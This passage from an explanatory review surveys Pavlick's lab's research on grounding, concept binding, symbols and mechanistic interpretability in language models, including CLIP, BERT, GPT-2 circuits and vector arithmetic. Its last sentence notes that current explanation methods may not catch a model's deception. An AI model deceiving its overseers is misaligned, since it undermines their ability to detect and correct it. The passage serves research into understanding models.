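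In 2023, Pavlick declined to treat this result as evidence that grounding doesn't matter, even though she was arguing for a similar conclusion. The models had seen a narrow range of language, mostly about cooking in VideoBERT's case, and they may have combined pictures and words badly. A comparison like this can't show whether images are unhelpful in general or only when used this way.

CLIP gives a clearer example of what image training can leave out. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), a study by the lab and collaborators, tested whether CLIP can bind concepts, or track which property or position belongs to which object. For each image of computer-drawn shapes, CLIP chose among five captions, so guessing would score 20%.

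With one object in the picture, CLIP picked the right color and shape 92% of the time on the main test set. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong captions included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and CLIP's accuracy ranged from 7% to 31%, depending on the combinations tested. It almost never chose a caption with both the color and the shape wrong, so it recognized the colors and shapes but not which color went with which shape.

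CLIP did even worse on spatial relations. For pictures of a cylinder in front of a cube, it scored 0%, far below guessing, because it always chose captions that named the right two objects but reversed their order or gave the opposite relation. This was one of two arrangements left out of training. Before fine-tuning, CLIP scored 15% on the other and 27% on the 20 types of scene used for training. Fine-tuning raised the 27% to about 50%, but accuracy on both left-out arrangements was then zero. Language encoders designed to combine word meanings by explicit rules didn't solve the problem either.

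Later research suggests that CLIP's vectors do contain the missing information. According to *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, information about whole objects can be recovered from CLIP's image vectors and text vectors separately, but CLIP still behaves as if it had an unordered bag of concepts when it matches images to text. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) makes the same distinction. BERT's failure on HANS was similar. The network encoded the structure, but its answers didn't reflect it.

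### Do networks have symbols?

Binding is easy for a system of symbols. It can represent "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo" by putting the same symbol for Jo in different slots. Many cognitive scientists think human thought needs something like this, and that neural networks lack it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of that view, listed conditions that concepts must meet. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned several of them into unit tests, small checks like those programmers run on software. They chose Fodor partly because his conditions match ideas from formal linguistics that were highlighted as weak points of neural networks in Pavlick's review *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, published earlier that year.

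Their images show simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names like "dax" and "blick". Each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a clean or fuzzy outline. Five image networks had to pass these tests:

- Grounded: if only the shape changes in the picture, the name changes as it should.
- Reusable: one probe can detect "oval" in every class that contains ovals, including classes it didn't train on.
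- Modular: removing "oval" from the network's vector leaves the layout and outline intact.
- Causal: after that removal, the network can no longer name classes that depend on "oval", and still names the rest.

The networks passed the first three tests but failed the causal one. That failure matters because it leaves the usual worry about probes, that the network may not use what they find. Lovering and Pavlick suspected their method of removing a concept, because it deleted only the most obvious direction that marked the concept in the vector, and the network might have relied on what was left. They considered it an open question whether the network uses the concepts.

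The tests are also easier than they sound. "Grounded" here means labeling pictures correctly under controlled changes, which is much less than Bender and Koller ask for. A dax is a list of features, with nothing like the difference between Jo loving Sam and Sam loving Jo. Two of the five networks were versions of CLIP's image encoder, so a network can pass these tests and still fail to bind.

Logical words are harder to learn from text, since "and" and "or" fit into the same places in a sentence and neither names anything you can point at. In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) trained small language models on artificial sentences of logic. They gave AND, OR and NOT five synonyms each, and checked whether a model's vectors for the five ANDs were closer to each other than to those for the ORs.

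They wrote four sets of 100,000 training sentences, which differed in how much the text revealed about meaning. The first could include any grammatical sentence. The second left out contradictions, such as "A and not A". In the third, each sentence was the shortest that would tell a listener which of several situations held. The fourth added the truth value of every variable after each sentence, which is about as much information about meaning as text can give.

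Every model separated NOT from the other operators, which is easy because NOT applies to one thing and the others join two. Only one model, a small transformer trained with the truth values, fully separated AND from OR. Models that had never seen a contradiction still wrote a few, in at most about 3% of their sentences. These models had fewer than 600,000 parameters, and Traylor and colleagues examined only the vectors for individual symbols, not what later layers did with them, so the result is a poor guide to what large models can learn. But it counts against the idea that the relations between words are always there in the text for any model to pick up.

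### Pavlick's position

In the 2023 article, Pavlick uses results like these to argue that language models could turn out to be good models of how people understand language. The article distinguishes performance from competence. A system can get an answer right by a shortcut, or wrong despite having the relevant ability, so test scores alone reveal little about what it understands, and researchers have to examine its internal processing. Until they know how the models work, Pavlick argues, nobody can assert that this processing resembles human thought or that it doesn't. The claim about language models covers only how adults understand language, because children don't learn it by reading the internet.

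Pavlick accepts that human thought needs symbols in some form. Even Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in their 1988 critique, granted that a neural network could implement a symbolic system. Experiments are needed to settle whether networks learn to do so without anyone building it in. Pavlick cites the reusable, modular concepts from the unit tests, the probes of BERT, and studies in which changing a network's internal values or switching off subnetworks changed its behavior as expected. Her article doesn't mention that the unit tests found no causal role for those concepts. She does acknowledge in it that there was not yet good evidence of logical inference or variable binding in networks, both of which are central to what symbols are for.

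In discussing grounding, Pavlick separates two demands that critics often treat as one. One is that meaning requires an intention to communicate. Pavlick answers this with conceptual role semantics, the theory that a symbol gets its meaning mainly from its role in thinking and inference. For example, someone who invents a notation to work out a private problem means something by it, even if they don't intend to tell anyone. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use the same theory to defend language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*.

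The other demand is for a connection to the world, for example through perception. Pavlick first replies by appealing again to conceptual role, since people understand "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" without having anyone to point to. Her second reply accepts that words must refer to things, but says the connection can be indirect. Readers of her article who have never met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, can still use the name to refer to her because they got it from someone who has. A language model trained on what people wrote about red things would be connected to those things in the same indirect way.

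These replies depend on rival theories, since the chain is unnecessary if conceptual role is enough. Pavlick says it doesn't matter for the article which theory is right, because the aim is to show that informed people can disagree. The replies are good enough to support that modest conclusion. Pavlick also says that the article deliberately argues for what seems to be the minority view among researchers closest to the question.

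In March 2023, Pavlick took the same side in a public debate at New York University on whether language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding. She, David Chalmers and Gary Lupyan argued that they don't, against Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning.

### Where the argument is weakest

The grandmother example leaves out how much the reader already knows. A reader who has never met Jean Pavlick has met old women, families and people with names, and can build the new meaning from those experiences. A text-only model has learned no words from direct experience, so it can only connect words to more text, as in the Chinese room. *Language writ large* similarly argues that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that lets people connect words to the things they refer to. Pavlick's best reply is that congenitally blind children learn language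 much as sighted children do, but blind children can still touch, hear and want things.

The experiments support the argument better than the example does. If a model has learned the right relations from text, it needs only a few first-hand words, and Patel and Pavlick's results suggest that GPT-3 could make some use of a few. But the strong version of the claim requires an isomorphism between the model's concepts and grounded ones, a mapping that preserves every concept and every relation between them. Pavlick argues that in that case the two "might as well be the same". Neither GPT-3's 23% on new colors nor BEIT's rackets and bats comes close to an isomorphism. They support a partial match, which is still more than one would expect from Bender and Koller's argument.

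Text-only models are also less common than they were. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière look back on their 2023 argument and note that language models have since become more multimodal and that developers more often build them into systems that use tools. But *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* argues that efforts to ground language in vision, action or dialogue often fall short of full grounding, and that connecting a model to sensors and motors leaves a major gap between its representations and embodied experience.

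## What computations do language models carry out inside?

A probe is a poor guide to how a model computes its answer, because it can extract information from the model's vectors that the model doesn't use. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer to take two numbers, a and b, and output the remainder of a² + b after division by 113. An ordinary probe could read b² from the network's vectors with 100% accuracy, although the network didn't use b². The vectors identify b, so the probe itself could learn to match each b to its square.

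Researchers use interventions to test whether a network uses a particular component. They switch the component off, scale its output up or down, or replace its output with one saved from another prompt. If the answer changes as they predicted, that is evidence that the network was using the component. They can make many such changes to find a circuit, the set of components that together carry out a task.

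### From Poland to Warsaw

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, and the model normally converts only the final version of that vector into a predicted word. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied the same conversion after every layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In their main example, the prompt gave GPT2-Medium the capital of Somalia and asked for the capital of Poland. A second version of the prompt also stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. GPT2-Medium has 24 layers, and the predictions after each of the first 12 were nonsense for both prompts.

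| Layer | Answer not in the prompt | Answer in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | St | St |
| 15 | Poland | St |
| 16–18 | Poland | Warsaw |
| 19–23 | Warsaw | Warsaw |

When the model has to recall Poland's capital, its prediction is "Poland" in earlier layers and then changes abruptly to "Warsaw". "Poland" never appears as a prediction if the model can copy the answer from the prompt. The change from country to city happened at about the same relative depth in models from the smallest GPT-2 to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

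In GPT2-Medium, the feed-forward network at layer 19 makes the switch from country to capital. The vector before this step, x, converts to "Poland". The network adds a vector o, and x + o converts to "Warsaw". Surprisingly, adding the same o to a vector that converts to "China" gives "Beijing". This resembles word2vec, an older system with one fixed vector per word, in which the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen".

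To test whether o works without any hint about capitals, the researchers used meaningless prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which GPT2-Medium would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs in the top layers with the saved o, the right capital became the top prediction for 21.3% of countries, and its average rank rose from about 10th to 3rd. A similar vector for capitalizing words succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for past tenses only 7.8%. In about 37% of the capital cases, o had no real effect, perhaps because the model had never learned those capitals well.

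The mechanism also seems to be limited to one-to-one relations. A country has one capital, but many people share a nationality and many countries share an official language. On these many-to-one tasks, the person or country never became the top prediction partway through the model's layers. GPT2-Medium still got 73% of the nationalities and 71% of the languages right, so it must use another method, which the experiment doesn't identify. In the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, the vector for capitalizing words worked well, but the other two had weaker effects.

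*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) offers a possible reason for the modest success rates. A model's vector for "boat" contains information about the word's spelling as well as its meaning, including its first letter and its resemblance to "coat". According to the paper, word2vec-style arithmetic works only in the part of the space that represents meaning.

Merullo and colleagues got a clearer result from a cruder intervention. They removed 24 of BLOOM's feed-forward networks, with 39 billion parameters in total, and tested the model on questions about the colors of objects in a list. Accuracy fell by 17% when the answer was a word from the prompt, but by 73%, to 1%, when the model had to capitalize that word. The feed-forward networks thus seem to matter most for producing text that isn't in the prompt, while attention can do most of the copying.

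### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Copying an answer from the prompt and recalling one from training can give different results. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries with wrong capitals, producing about 63,000 prompts.

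The choice depended partly on how often the names appeared in the training data, which is public for the Pythia models. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave the capital it had memorized. It was also less likely to accept a common city, such as Beijing, than an obscure one, such as Palikir. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the memorized answer more often.

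Because the running vector is a sum, the researchers could calculate how much each attention head added to the scores of "London" and "Warsaw". In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, one head in layer 15 stood out for favoring memorized capitals. Multiplying its contribution by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the paper's abstract) and cut memorized answers from 43% to 4%. Increasing its contribution raised memorized answers only to 50%.

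This head's weights mostly promote geographical words, so it would be wrong to call it a switch between memory and prompt. On questions about other subjects, such as which company developed a product, the same change reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. On questions about capitals, the change also affected how the model phrased its answers. The number that began with "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440. Much of the effect may therefore come from the model repeating the prompt's sentence, which Yu and colleagues suspected but didn't test.

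### Recalling facts in other languages

In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, including Pavlick, used the same layer-by-layer reading to study why models recall facts less well outside English. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in six languages. When the model correctly answered a Japanese prompt, the English answer typically became the top-ranked one around layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. The model seemed to recall the fact in English and then translate it.

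The model answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared partway through the model's computation, but the model mistranslated it into the target language. In the rest, the correct English answer never became the model's top candidate. The translation errors are odd because the model could translate 56.1% of the answers when asked to. Lu and colleagues found that the model used the same late layers to translate on request as it did when answering questions, but only some of the same neurons.

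To fix this, the researchers averaged the model's layer 21 vectors over translation prompts and subtracted the average over recall prompts. Adding the difference during recall raised the share of correct English answers that the model translated correctly from 39.56% to 67.74%. A second vector, derived from prompts with worked examples, strengthened the recall step. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19.04 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. Unlike the London experiment, this one improved answers that a user might want. Neither vector was specific to one language, but both help only when the model has already learned the fact.

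### One circuit for two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium to test a common objection to circuit research, that each circuit explains only one narrow task. If a model had a separate circuit for everything it does, a complete list of them would be no easier to understand than the model.

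In the first task, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert and then continues "Robert gave a ring to". The model should predict "Matthew". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit for this in a smaller GPT-2. Some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Inhibition heads then make later heads, called mover heads, attend less to "Robert". The mover heads copy the name they attend to most, which is now "Matthew". In the second task, the prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of the pencil.

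To find the heads that affect the answer, the researchers ran the model on two prompts with different answers, such as one in which Robert gives the ring and one in which Matthew does. They copied one head's output from the first run into the second, kept the later heads at their original values to isolate that head's direct effect, and measured how much the answer changed. They then looked for earlier heads that affect the ones they had found.

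Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. The color circuit lacked three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Its three additional heads collect information about which object the question asks about. The 78% is rough because it depends on a cutoff for which heads count, and there is no settled way to measure overlap. Still, not every pair of circuits overlaps this much. A known GPT-2 circuit for judging which number is greater shares almost nothing with the one for names.

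GPT2-Medium always preferred the right name, but got only 49.6% of the colors right. It always answered with one of the three listed colors, so its errors came from failing to rule out the other two. When the researchers forced the four missing heads to attend to the wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

This repair requires knowing which colors are wrong, so no one could use it in practice. Part of the gain is also unsurprising, since the negative mover head, which lowers the scores of the words it attends to, brought accuracy to 78.1% on its own. The three inhibition heads are better evidence, because they alone raised accuracy to 81.5% and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the circuit for names.

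### How information passes between layers

An inhibition head and a mover head are in different layers, so the first must add something to the running vector that the second can pick out. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these channels in the weights of GPT-2 Small. They started from an existing measure, the composition score:

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

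Here W₁ is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, W₂ is the matrix that determines what the later head reads, and ‖W‖ is the overall size of a matrix W. The score is high if the earlier head writes in the directions the later head reads. In practice the scores were very noisy, and pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

Splitting each head up with singular value decomposition, a standard technique, made the interactions stand out. The technique breaks a head's matrix into 64 pieces, each of which writes along a single direction. In one inhibition head, a single piece scored five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the top-scoring piece of an inhibition head usually weakened inhibition by 7–14%.

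Moving a head's output along one of these directions switched the mover head's attention between the first name and the second, whatever the names were, so the channel seems to carry a position in a list rather than a particular name. The channel isn't the whole mechanism, since swapping its contents between two nearly identical sentences almost erased the model's preference for the right name but changed its answer to the other name only 35% of the time.

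The channel also helps explain why language models can fail when a list is reordered. In the "laundry list" task, the prompt names several objects, then names all but one of them again in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. Three directions from the inhibition heads form a three-dimensional space in which each position in the list has its own region. With about nine or ten objects, the regions become small and start to break up. When the researchers moved the vector to the region for the correct object, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. As with the colors, the researchers had to know the correct object's position before making the change.

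Merullo and colleagues relied on years of other people's research on GPT-2 Small. Their method also can't calculate some of the scores in models that encode word positions by rotating vectors, as Llama does.

### Looking for parts without knowing where they are

Attention heads are convenient to study because designers build them in as separate units, but a network may divide its work differently. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked instead for any subset of weights that handles one part of a task. Whether such subsets exist bears on the debate over symbols.

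In one task, a network saw four pictures, each showing two shapes, and had to find the odd one out. In three of the pictures, one shape was inside the other and touching it. A network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately and combine them, or learn what the whole arrangement looks like.

After training the network, the researchers froze its weights and trained a mask that keeps some weights and switches off the rest. They trained the mask on a version of the task where only "inside" mattered, with a penalty for every weight it kept. If the network has a separate part for "inside", the remaining subnetwork should detect "inside" but not "touching". Switching off that subnetwork in the full model should leave it able to detect "touching" but not "inside".

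The results mostly fit that pattern, both for image networks and for a small BERT that judged whether subjects agreed with verbs. But the separation was seldom complete. In a task that combined counting with touching, one image network had a compact part for touching, while counting was spread out. Choosing which weights to keep is also a form of training, so a mask could create an ability that the network never had. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure on untrained networks as a control, and three results were no better than the control. Pretraining made the parts more consistently separate in the language models but not in the image networks.

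Even when the experiment succeeds, it shows that a network has separate parts, not that the network can combine them correctly in new cases. The researchers must also guess in advance what the parts are.

Circuit probing, from the paper with the a² + b network, uses masks to test for quantities that a network might calculate on the way to its answer. The mask selects neurons within one attention block or feed-forward network so that their outputs form a separate cluster for each value of the quantity. A simple classifier, given one example per value, then tests whether the clusters hold on new data. For b², circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so it correctly rejected a quantity that ordinary probes had found.

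Circuit probing can also help determine which of two possible algorithms a network uses. A network trained to calculate a² − b² could multiply (a + b) by (a − b), but circuit probing showed that it calculated the two squares. In another network, which learned two tasks with one shared step, removing the circuit for that step cut accuracy on both tasks to under 4%. Removing the circuit for a step that only one task needed left accuracy on the other task at 28% or 48%, depending on the step. This suggests that the circuits are partly separate, though removing one also did considerable damage to the task that didn't need it.

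In GPT-2 Small, Lepori and colleagues found a circuit in layer 6 that tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Removing it made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while removing the same number of random neurons did no harm. They couldn't find the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium, and they warn that a failed search doesn't prove a computation is absent.

### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

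A model can learn in training that "green" is usually an adjective (in-weights learning) and still infer from context that it is a noun in "The child sat on the main green" (in-context learning). *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) studied a demanding case of in-context learning, in which a word's own vector is random and the model must infer its part of speech from the rest of the sentence. People can do the same with nonsense words, as in "the gluck is wug".

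In BERT models saved at different points in training, a probe could distinguish nouns from adjectives among these random words early on, but by the end of training it did no better than chance. When the researchers swapped the noun and adjective in a sentence, as in "The happy is dog", the fully trained models mostly represented each word's usual part of speech rather than the one expected in its new position. Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, but the researchers could also score the answers of small transformers trained on artificial sentences, and there too the ability appeared early and faded.

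To fix this, they repeatedly reset the word vectors during the first part of training, so that the model couldn't rely on them, and then stopped resetting them. The small models then used memorized information for common words and context for rare or new ones. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with a related method worked on a simple logic task, but whether it would help a large model is unknown.

Two other studies from 2024 compare this kind of learning with people's. Jacob Russin, Pavlick and Michael Frank examined how the order of examples affects learning. People do better with similar examples grouped when a task follows a simple rule, and with examples mixed when it doesn't. In-context learning showed the first pattern and in-weights learning the second. Aaron Traylor, with Merullo, Frank and Pavlick, trained a small transformer on a task modeled on tests of working memory. Its attention heads came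 to control what the model stored and what it later read out, much like the "gates" that neuroscientists attribute to circuits between the frontal cortex and the striatum. Nobody had built these gates into the transformer, but the similarity doesn't mean that the brain performs the task in the same way.

In 2026, Lepori and co-authors at Google reported that language models struggle to use representations they have learned from a prompt.

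### Larger models

Apart from the removal of BLOOM's feed-forward networks, the interventions described here were on models with at most six billion parameters, and the most detailed were on versions of GPT-2. Some findings carry over to other models. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that models from GPT-2 to the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 recall facts through a common series of steps, with or without examples in the prompt. But a finding can fail to transfer even between fairly similar models. The results on capitals were weaker in GPT-J, and the agreement circuit was not found in GPT2-Medium.

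Since 2024, researchers have extracted features from models with billions of parameters using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a long list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change from one training run to the next. It also describes circuit searches in large language models, but concludes that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities, and that it isn't clear whether current methods can catch serious failures such as deception.
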